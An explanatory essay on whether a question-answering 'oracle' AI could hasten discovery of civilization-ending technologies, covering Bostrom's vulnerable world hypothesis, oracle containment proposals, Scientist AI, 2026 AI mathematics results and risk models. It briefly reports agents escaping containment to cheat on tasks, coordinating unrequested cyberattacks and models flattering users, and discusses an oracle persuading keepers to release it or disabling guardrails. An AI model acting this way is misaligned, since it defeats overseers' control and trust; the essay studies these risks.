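# Oracle AI and the Risk of Discovering Black-Ball Technologies

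## Black-ball technologies and oracle AI

A black-ball technology is an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term in a 2019 paper about whether technological progress could make civilization unstable. An oracle AI is an AI system that affects the world only by answering questions. AI safety researchers have studied oracles mainly as a possible alternative to AI systems that act on their own.

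An oracle that did decades of research in a short time might tell its users about a black-ball technology before anyone had a defense against it. Bostrom's 2019 paper does not discuss oracles, so this concern is partly published argument and partly inference.

### The urn and the easy bomb

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. The balls represent possible ideas, discoveries and inventions, and nobody can put one back after drawing it. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been shades of gray (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck because he sees no sign that technology policy has been especially careful or wise.

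Bostrom counts scientific ideas, procedures and ways of organizing people as technologies, along with machines. Under this definition, an oracle's text answer can itself be a ball.

Bostrom's main illustration starts with a true story. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the extraction of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Nuclear bombs turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one.

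Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret but could not have done so. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea further. Even if he had convinced President Roosevelt and the government had banned nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, physicists who had lost their field would have speculated about the reason, and some would have guessed correctly. Careless or disgruntled employees would have leaked information, spies would have carried the secret abroad, and foreign scientists would have made the discovery themselves.

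The government might then try to control the materials. It could hardly eliminate metal. It could ban glass and seize batteries, but it would probably find the political will only after several cities had been destroyed, and by then people would have hidden supplies. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, people abandon the cities and give up electricity and glass, and the authorities enforce the ban with informants, police raids and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb. Even then, people would remember how to build one, and could do it again once they had relearned how to make sheet glass and generate electricity.

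In the real world, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no non-state group is believed ever to have had one. The other history could have occurred without Szilard behaving any differently, because the difference between the two is a fact about physics that he did not know when he went out for his walk.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH) is the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's more precise version, if technological development continues, civilization will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make its devastation "extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is a world order with three features:

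- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, particularly where countries see vital security interests at stake.
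- Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than 50 percent that lasts over a decade. Bostrom sets the threshold well short of extinction because he wants to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies, and he thinks a lesser catastrophe could be enough.

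He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but holds that the available evidence makes it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis does not imply doom, since a civilization might achieve stabilization by changing the world order so that an existing vulnerability does not lead to catastrophe.

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- Type-0: a technology carries a hidden risk, and its discovery leads by default to devastation by accident. The people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had coordinated well, because they misjudged the costs.
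- Type-1: a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Easy nukes are the model case.
- Type-2a: powerful actors are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to do it. An example is a technology that lets whichever nuclear power strikes first escape retaliation.
- Type-2b: a great many actors have incentives to do something slightly damaging, and the damage adds up to devastation. Bostrom's example is a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the real one.

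The harder a technology is to make or use, the more destructive it must be to create a Type-1 vulnerability. Bostrom thinks the world might not quite count as vulnerable if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, but it would if the same effort produced a weapon able to kill billions.

An oracle could reduce Type-0 risk by catching errors in scientists' predictions. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing. Type-1 is more worrying because the missing ingredient may be knowledge, which an oracle supplies.

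### What an oracle is, and why its answers can be dangerous

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) gives the standard definition of an oracle: an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes the usual arrangement, in which the system is confined, has no physical manipulators, and can be reached only through text messages. It contrasts oracles with "genies", which try to carry out their owners' wishes, and "sovereigns", which act on their own goals. The boundaries are not entirely settled. The *Oracle* entry in Arbital, an online reference work, classes oracles as a subtype of genie intended only to answer questions safely.

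Most of this literature is about an oracle that has its own goals. A very intelligent system might persuade its keepers to release it, or hide a trap in a design that they then build. As precautions, the companion paper proposes limiting the oracle to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", resetting it after each run, or thoroughly checking a random sample of its answers, chosen after it has given them. It also proposes putting the same question to several different oracles that cannot communicate, on the theory that they are unlikely to give the same lie.

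The checks on answers mostly test honesty, and a dangerous answer can pass them all. If a black-ball technology exists and someone asks about it, a random audit will confirm that the answer is correct, and independent oracles will agree on it. Limiting the oracle to "yes" and "no" gives more protection because each answer can contain less information. But a capable reader may still learn where to look from a "yes" to the right question.

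The oracle literature acknowledges the problem. The companion paper grants in passing that an oracle's answers "might in themselves be dangerous", cites earlier work by Bostrom, and returns to the question of control. This danger is an information hazard, which Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Making an oracle truthful therefore does not remove the danger and, if anything, increases it, since a false account of how to build a weapon would fail when somebody tried it.

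The hazard does not require technical detail either. *Types of information hazards*, an Effective Altruism Forum page that collects Bostrom's definitions, distinguishes data hazards, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon, from idea hazards, where a general idea creates risk without a detailed specification. In the easy-nukes story, Szilard's insight is an idea hazard because someone inventive enough could work out the details.

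Confining the oracle does little to reduce this risk, because its operators intend to release its answers. Even if the oracle has no goals of its own, the people who read those answers may have a motive to use them destructively. These people are the apocalyptic residual in the case of a Type-1 vulnerability, and fairly ordinary governments in the case of Type-2a.

### Scientist AI, chat models and agents

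Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is a current proponent of AI that answers questions but has no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI, which combines a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both keep explicit track of uncertainty. The first of three proposed uses for Scientist AI is to help human scientists "dramatically accelerate scientific progress". The others are to act as a guardrail on AI agents and to support research on building smarter AI safely.

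*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal safety case for a Predictor. The Predictor takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), which approximates the probability that y is true given x, the training data and the system's prior assumptions. Two design choices are meant to keep the Predictor from acquiring goals. First, the training data label most human text as "someone claimed this" instead of as fact, so that the system learns to explain what people say without adopting their aims. Second, training never rewards a prediction for what happens in the world after its release. The paper proves that, under stated assumptions, such training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor.

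LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, counts affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness among the pillars of agency. Scientist AI is supposed to have no goals, so the design goes further than a box, which restricts a system's affordances but not its goals.

Even so, the safety case does not cover this danger. Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse by people who deliberately deploy an honest Predictor in harmful ways, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) repeats this limit. The design does include a guardrail that withholds an answer when releasing it would raise the predicted probability of specified harms too far above what it would be with no answer. This would catch some dangerous answers, but the prediction is only as good as the system's data and assumptions, and past data may not reveal a black ball.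 Someone who controls the surrounding software could presumably also switch the guardrail off. The Predictor's modest output offers little protection, since a user could propose one candidate method after another and ask how likely each is to work.

Scientist AI is still in development. In September 2026 Canada and Germany announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars for the project, according to LawZero (2026). Bengio has since told CBS News that LawZero has shifted toward shorter-term goals (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, 2026). He also said that even if alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) were solved, humans would still have to be stopped from using very powerful AI against one another. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and that they will first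 serve as guardrails on other AI systems.

Today's chat models look like oracles because a user types a question and reads an answer, but their training is quite different. Developers first train them to imitate human writing and then reward the answers that human evaluators prefer. Bengio and colleagues argue that this training favors outputs that steer people, and they cite flattery of users as a current symptom. Agents are even less like oracles, because they use tools and take actions. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks and coordinated on cyberattacks that nobody had specified, none of which a pure oracle could do directly.

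The differences matter less for the hazard in the answers. Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, has tested roughly 30 leading models on 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The models were right about half the time and the best about 67 percent of the time, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In most cases they answered even when they recognized that a question might be dual-use. This suggests that a system may notice a risky question and still answer it, though the test did not involve black-ball technologies.

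### The argument in six premises

Put together, the case that an oracle could lead civilization to a black ball runs as follows:

1. The urn contains at least one black ball that research can reach.
2. An oracle speeds discovery. It shortens the time from a question to a finding (compression), in dangerous fields as well as harmless ones.
3. Faster discovery raises the total risk of devastation.
4. Many people could use the dangerous answer, because acting on it takes little money, skill or rare material.
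5. Adequate defenses arrive later than the answer, which leaves a defense gap: a period in which the capability is usable and protection is not yet in place.
6. Neither restraint in what people ask (selective questioning) nor global surveillance fully compensates.

A sufficiently capable oracle therefore makes civilizational devastation more likely, even if it is truthful, confined and without goals.

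The argument needs all six premises. Someone who gave each premise a probability of 80 percent, conditional on the earlier ones, would give all six together about 26 percent. This is the probability that the argument holds by this route, not the probability of devastation, since there are other routes. For example, a Type-2a version could drop premise 4, because a technology that rewards striking first is dangerous even if only two governments have it.

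The premises also differ in how much published support they have. Premise 1, the VWH, has critics, and its own author leaves open whether it is true. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* supports premise 2, saying that an AI able to reason a thousand times faster than a human would greatly speed up all types of research, but it doubts that researchers' speed of thought is the main limit on progress in computer hardware. Recent events also give premise 2 some support, at least in mathematics. The Economist reports in *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* (2026) that OpenAI published solutions to more than 300 open questions in a single day.

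Premise 3 does not follow from the urn model. In Bostrom's model, if research continues and the urn contains a black ball, someone eventually draws it, with or without an oracle. Taken literally, this means an oracle changes when the ball is drawn but not the total risk. The premise needs a further reason why an early draw is worse than a late one.

Premise 4 takes its standard of ease from the definition of a Type-1 vulnerability, but it is again an inference that a written answer would become a working capability that many people would have. Premise 5 draws on Bostrom's idea that a vulnerability opens with a discovery and closes once protective technology becomes reasonably affordable, though he allows that for some weapons it may never close. He does not consider an oracle that could work on the defense as well as the weapon.

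On premise 6, he is more pessimistic about restraint than about surveillance. He thinks a general halt to technological development is hardly realistic and would be ruinous, though narrower measures, such as restricting access to some laboratory equipment, could give partial protection. In his view, being able to deal with any invention that lets individuals cause mass destruction would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, and in some scenarios the system would have to be running before the discovery. An oracle would shorten the time available to build the system.

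## What an oracle speeds up in discovery and what it leaves slow

An oracle shortens the reading and thinking parts of research. It has no direct effect on the time it takes to build an instrument, run a trial or wait for a result. How much sooner a discovery arrives therefore depends on how much of the work is reading and thinking.

### The stages of a discovery

Most discoveries involve six kinds of work: choosing a question, searching for ideas, reasoning, experimenting, checking the result and spreading it. Researchers rarely do these in order, since they may go back to searching for ideas after an experiment fails.

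In the usual oracle design a person chooses the question, and choosing well can be a large part of the work. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warned in September 2026 that even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it. AI systems may have begun to generate questions themselves. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that after OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026, several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the problems itself, because they were very specific or went against expert opinion. OpenAI did not answer a question about this.

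An oracle can search for ideas much faster than a person can, and sometimes the search turns up the whole answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 found existing solutions to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains. The keeper of the problem list had missed these solutions, and in October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved the open problems itself. The false claim embarrassed OpenAI, but finding the papers was useful.

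An oracle saves the most time on reasoning, because it can work through a problem faster than a person can, and many copies can run in parallel.

An oracle can reduce the number of experiments people need to run by picking out the most informative ones and by predicting results that existing theory already settles. But it cannot run experiments itself, and finding out whether a treatment remains effective after five years still takes five years.

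Checking time varies by field. In mathematics, a computer can do much of the checking. In laboratory science, checking usually means repeating the experiment, so it takes about as long as the original did.

Spreading a result is slow because other people have to understand and believe it. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who found OpenAI's solution to one of his favorite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". This slows science, but it would not slow someone who wanted to use a dangerous answer in secret, because they would have nobody to convince and would only need to check that the answer worked.

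### What existing data leave open

Some questions have answers that nobody could work out from the data people have today, however long they thought. Suppose that theories A and B give the same probability to everything anyone has observed. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, gives:

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(data | A) / P(data | B)]

The last factor equals 1, so the data don't change the odds between the two theories. An oracle could still help by showing that A is inconsistent, or that old data bear on the question in a way people had overlooked. It could also identify a new measurement for which the theories predict different results, but somebody would then have to make that measurement.

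Physics has several questions of this kind. Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, points out that quantum theory can be extended in very many logically consistent ways. One open question is whether gravity obeys quantum rules. Standard theories of quantum gravity predict that two objects can become entangled (linked in a quantum way) through gravity alone, while theories with a classical gravitational field predict that they cannot. Physicists know how to test this in principle, but the experiments are not feasible with present technology.

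Kent puts the probability that gravity is not quantum at 25 percent. An oracle might offer a better estimate, but it could not replace the experiment. It could perhaps design a cheaper one. Kent expects simpler versions of the experiment, which would rule out some of the alternatives, to become possible sooner.

### The speed-up calculation

Suppose a research program would take 20 years, with 14 spent on reasoning and 6 on experiments. If an oracle makes the reasoning 100 times faster, the 14 years shrink to 0.14 years, or about seven weeks. The experiments still take 6 years, so the program takes 6.14 years, a speed-up of about 3.3 times.

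A faster oracle would hardly improve on this. Even if the reasoning took no time, the program would still last 6 years, a 3.33-fold speed-up.

In general, if reasoning makes up a share *r* of the work and becomes *k* times faster, then:

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − *r*) + *r*/*k*]

This formula is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a computer program runs when only part of it speeds up. The table applies it to a 20-year research program in which reasoning becomes 100 times faster.

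| Share of the work that is reasoning | Time with the oracle | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.1 years | 2.0 |
| 70% | 6.14 years | 3.3 |
| 90% | 2.18 years | 9.2 |
| 99% | about 5 months | 50 |
| 100% | about 10 weeks | 100 |

An oracle removes almost all the time from discoveries that need almost no experiments. Raising the share of reasoning in a project from 90 to 100 percent raises the speed-up from 9-fold to 100-fold. An oracle would therefore change the order in which discoveries arrive as well as their dates. Two programs that would each have taken 20 years could end ten years apart if one needs a laboratory for half of that time and the other needs almost none.

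The calculation assumes that the oracle does not change the experiments. If better planning also made half of them unnecessary, the 20-year program would take 3.14 years, a speed-up of 6.4. The calculation also omits the time people spend checking and spreading the result. Including it would lower the speed-up.

### The dispute over experimental bottlenecks

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total amount of thinking that AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would grow far faster than it ever has.

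Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had made a similar forecast for biology in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He thought powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. One of his reasons was that some discoveries are delayed for years because nobody has the idea. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of bacteria's immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could be used to edit genes.

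Amodei also listed the things that would hold AI back. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, data are often missing, some systems are too complex to predict, and laws and institutions slow people down. His forecast accounts for these limits, but it describes a system that does everything biologists do, including directing laboratory work. An oracle would do less. For the 20-year program above to finish in 2 years, the tenfold speed-up Amodei had in mind, people would have to cut the experiments from 6 years to 1.86, and an oracle could only advise them on how.

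In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos limits what any intelligence can predict, because small uncertainties in a chaotic system grow exponentially. Weather simulations are useful for a few days, but after about 10 days they do worse than a guess based on the historical climate of the place. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring the initial conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days. Some uncertainty will always remain, because quantum physics rules out perfect measurement.

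One reader replied that people would ask a well-designed oracle for plans, not for predictions of unpredictable things, and that it would produce plans that did not depend on such predictions. This seems right for inventions. Chaos limits what an oracle could predict much more than what it could design. An engineer can build an engine without knowing where each molecule of burning fuel will go, and the same is true of weapons.

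The two sides disagree mainly about how much of research is experiment. MacAskill and Moorhouse have a strong case when a discovery lacks an idea, as CRISPR did. More thinking helps much less when the discovery lacks a measurement, and an oracle has no robots to take it.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the best place to look for faster discovery, because mathematicians need few experiments. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, and most of the results came from one fixed procedure, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

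These results look much like an oracle's answers. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland thinks people should treat that claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work.

Many of the proofs put known results to new uses. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveyed 38 of the 372 families, chosen because their problems were prominent, and found that the most common pattern was an established method used in a new setting. One proof, for example, applied a 2009 theorem about computer circuits to a problem in number theory. If the proofs are correct, the results they rely on had been available for years, but nobody had combined them.

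Outside experts have checked only part of the release. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised fourteen others. In late November, Infobae reported that still only about 42 percent of the main results had a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, his group's AI checking tool found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had missed.

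Even after Lean accepts a proof, someone has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the claim in the paper. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) points out that one of OpenAI's manuscripts requires a two-dimensional object, but its Lean version omits the requirement. People make such mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems into Lean and reviewed them by hand, but AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) concludes that as checking by computer becomes easy, what remains scarce is experts who can judge what the computer has checked.

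OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, shows how different the two speeds can be. OpenAI says its agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalize and verify it (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the formal version, written in Lean, did not match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*). Liu also notes that the proof covers only fluids under an external force. Because the result took a large swarm of agents, it looks less like an oracle's answer than the October manuscripts do.

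More claims have followed. In late October, OpenAI announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. It also announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, but kept the 1,147 pages private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with them. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with the company's AI model, Claude. If the proof stands, it settles one of the most famous problems in mathematics. According to Liu, Alpöge released it as a Lean file of reportedly about 17 million lines, with a short explanatory note.

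Some answers are much easier to check. In July, Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim about polynomial maps. He had found the counterexample with another Claude model. It was a single explicit formula, and others verified it by computer within a day. A dangerous technique might be more like this counterexample than a thousand-page proof, since a person who tried it would find out whether it worked without understanding why.

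The speed-up is also very uneven. OpenAI published about one family of results for every eleven problems it tried. AI models solved 2 of the 68 open problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set within a fixed budget. Liu reports that Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, solved 4 on its own in a study of 700 Erdős problems. The three rates are not directly comparable, because the models, budgets and problems were different and outsiders have not checked all of OpenAI's results. But in each case the AI failed on most of the problems. A factor of 100 is therefore misleading for any one question, where an oracle may save decades or nothing. Somebody who can afford to ask thousands of questions will still get many answers.

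### Results that needed tools, laboratories or people

Even in mathematics, where discoveries don't need a laboratory, a model often does better with other software around it. Liu compares models working alone with the same or similar models inside systems that generate proofs, check them and try again. On one problem in algebra, GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof, while a system built on GPT-5.5 found a correct one in 44 minutes. On another, GPT-6 Astra failed even with an expert's guidance, but a system using the same model found a new proof in 20 hours without help. These cases come from the group that built the systems, and Liu selected them as examples. Still, they suggest that a plain question-and-answer oracle would miss some discoveries that the same model could make with more tools.

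The evidence from biology is less clear. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). A research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). The dispute over credit also makes the case a poor example of compression, because it is unclear how much of the discovery remained to be made when Claude became involved.

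Research on AI itself falls between the two, since its experiments run on computers. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all of the engineering in both case studies, but the original researchers rejected both results. Repeating one of the studies with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced much the same outcome. Two cases are very few, and stronger models have come out since, but the failures suggest that even when experiments run quickly, deciding what they mean can be a bottleneck.

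### Would an easy destructive technique need experiments?

A Type-1 vulnerability requires a technique that is easy to use, but that technique may still be hard to discover. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but he did not know which element could sustain one. The answer depended on the fission of uranium, which Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered by experiment in December 1938, to their surprise. An oracle with the data of 1933 could have come up with Szilard's idea and might have suggested what to measure, but it probably could not have predicted the results. Even in Bostrom's story of the easy bomb, discovering the method might have required a physics laboratory.

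Ease of use shortens some of the experimental work, because a technique that needs only common materials and a little time is also cheap and quick to test. Any slow part comes earlier, when researchers are establishing the facts that make the technique conceivable.

People have also experimented with common materials for centuries, so they have probably already found most of the easy techniques that can be discovered by chance. Any easy technique still undiscovered probably depends on a fact that nobody has measured or combines known facts in a way that nobody has thought of. An oracle would do little to speed up the discovery of an unmeasured fact, but it could find an overlooked combination in weeks. The mathematics of 2026 suggests that a field can contain many such combinations even after generations of experts have worked on it.

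Mathematics may be a poor guide to the physical world, however. A proof only needs correct reasoning, but a physical technique also has to work on real materials, and published data about those materials may be wrong or incomplete. Kent's view of physics is somewhat reassuring. He sees no plausible reason to expect a cheap new energy source that could also make devastating weapons, and he adds that nothing in subatomic physics since the 1930s suggests a new way of releasing energy. This is one physicist's judgment, and it does not cover chemistry, biology or software.

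Premise 2 is therefore strongest for a black ball that is already implicit in published knowledge, leaving aside whether a reader would have the practical skill to use it. If a black ball depends on a new measurement, an oracle might bring its discovery forward by only a few years.

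## Whether faster discovery raises total risk or only brings it forward

If researchers were going to discover a black-ball technology anyway, an oracle that speeds up research makes them discover it sooner. Whether this makes devastation more likely depends on whether civilization also becomes safe sooner.

### A race between discovery and safety

In the simplest model, each draw has the same small probability *p* of being black, people make *r* draws a year, and the world reaches stabilization after *T* years. From then on, a black ball no longer leads to catastrophe. The probability that at least one turns up before then is:

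probability = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*rT*)

Here 1 − *p* is the chance that a single draw is safe, and *rT* is the number of draws.

Suppose one draw in 10,000 is black, people make 100 draws a year, and stabilization takes 50 years. They make 5,000 draws in that time, and the chance of drawing at least one black ball is about 39 percent. If an oracle makes discovery ten times faster and stabilization still takes 50 years, they make 50,000 draws and the chance is about 99 percent. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the numbers only illustrate how much speed could matter.

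A draw can mean either a patent or a major breakthrough, as long as *p* and *r* use the same unit. The result depends almost entirely on the expected number of black balls, *prT*, which is 0.5 at the slower pace and 5 at the faster one.

The 99 percent figure assumes that stabilization still takes 50 years when everything else moves ten times faster. But protective inventions are draws too, so the oracle could also speed them up. Suppose the world becomes safe after 5,000 discoveries, however long they take. The oracle then cuts the wait from 50 years to 5, but people still make 5,000 draws, so they face the same 39 percent chance of a black ball, only sooner.

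An earlier catastrophe is still a loss for anyone who would have lived through the intervening years, though the benefits of research also come sooner. But premise 3 of the argument is that faster discovery raises the total risk, and in this version of the model it does not.

### How much of stabilization runs on the calendar

Stabilization would probably take years as well as new discoveries. An oracle might design an inspection system in an afternoon, but people would still have to build it, train inspectors and persuade governments to let the inspectors in. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bombs, and a shortage of ideas about physics did not cause the delay. Bostrom counts institutional designs as technologies, so the idea for a treaty is a draw from his urn, but getting countries to ratify it is not.

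People might meet the two requirements at the same time, making the necessary discoveries while they build institutions, or they might be unable to start building until they know what to build. The table shows the chance of a black ball before stabilization, with *p* kept at 1 in 10,000.

| What stabilization requires | 100 draws a year | 250 draws a year | 1,000 draws a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 39% | 71% | 99% |
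| 5,000 discoveries | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| 5,000 discoveries and 20 years of building, side by side | 39% | 39% | 86% |
| 3,000 discoveries, then 20 years of building | 39% | 55% | 90% |

If the world can build the necessary institutions while it makes the necessary discoveries, faster discovery adds no risk up to 250 draws a year, because at that pace or slower the discoveries take at least as long as the building. Above that pace, the world finishes the discoveries first and adds risk by continuing to draw until the institutions are ready. If building can start only after the discoveries, any increase in speed adds risk.

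In the last row, all the added risk comes from draws people make during construction. If they stopped drawing for those 20 years, the chance of a black ball would be 26 percent at any speed. People are unlikely to stop completely, but they could stop partially by not asking an oracle the riskiest questions.

Premise 3 therefore holds to the extent that research can be sped up but safety measures cannot. This seems likely for a Type-1 vulnerability, since Bostrom's proposed general remedy is preventive policing, which people have to build and run. It is less clear for a danger that a cheap invention could remove.

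### Risk per year and risk per discovery

In the urn model, all the danger comes from discovery, but some existing technologies also pose a continuing risk. Nuclear-armed states could go to war in any year, even if no one discovers anything new.

The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner call these two kinds of danger transition risk and state risk. Their 2024 paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, argues that state risk is a reason for faster research. A 1 percent annual risk adds up to about 39 percent over 50 years, but only about 5 percent if faster research ends the dangerous period after 5 years.

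How much risk faster discovery could avoid depends on how large the yearly risks are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in any year, or less than 0.006 percent over 50 years. For human-caused extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss, they use about 0.1 percent a year, or 5 percent over 50 years. Devastation by Bostrom's lower standard is presumably more likely.

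We can compare the two kinds of risk using the last row of the table, where a tenfold speed-up cuts the wait from 50 years to 23. At a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, avoiding those 27 years removes 0.027 expected catastrophes. But people also make 18,000 more draws, which add 1.8 expected black balls. Under these assumptions, the speed-up reduces total risk only if fewer than about one discovery in 670,000 is black. If the yearly risk were 1 percent, the threshold would be one in 67,000.

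### The economic case for acceleration

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with a hazard rate, the chance of an existential catastrophe per unit of time. They add it up over all future time to get the cumulative risk *X*, the area under the hazard curve. The probability that civilization survives is e^(−*X*).

Suppose the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. Faster progress then shortens the time civilization spends at each level, which makes the curve narrower but no higher, so *X* falls. If the area under the curve is infinite, catastrophe is certain on the current path. A temporary acceleration cannot change that, but a permanent one may make the area finite and survival possible. If technology stops advancing while the hazard is above zero, the hazard stays constant and catastrophe eventually follows, though at 0.1 percent a year the average wait is 1,000 years.

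Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain why the hazard could eventually fall by treating safety as a luxury. In their second model, a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. While people are poor, they value extra consumption highly, so the planner accepts the risks of new technology. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and the future becomes more valuable, so the planner spends more on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the resulting rise and fall in the hazard an "existential risk Kuznets curve".

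Survival is possible in this model only if γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, is greater than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner ran a simulation with γ at 1.5, growth of 2 percent a year and a present hazard of 0.1 percent. The hazard peaks after about 25 years, and civilization has a 65 percent chance of surviving. A sudden ten-year jump in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

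They treat draws from Bostrom's urn separately. For these draws, the effect of speed depends on an exponent, ζ (zeta), which describes how the hazard responds to the pace of discovery. At ζ = 1, each discovery carries the same risk however many others people are making at the time, so speed doesn't change the total risk. This matches the 5,000-discovery row of the table. Making discoveries all at once is more dangerous than making them in turn if ζ is greater than 1, and safer if ζ is less than 1.

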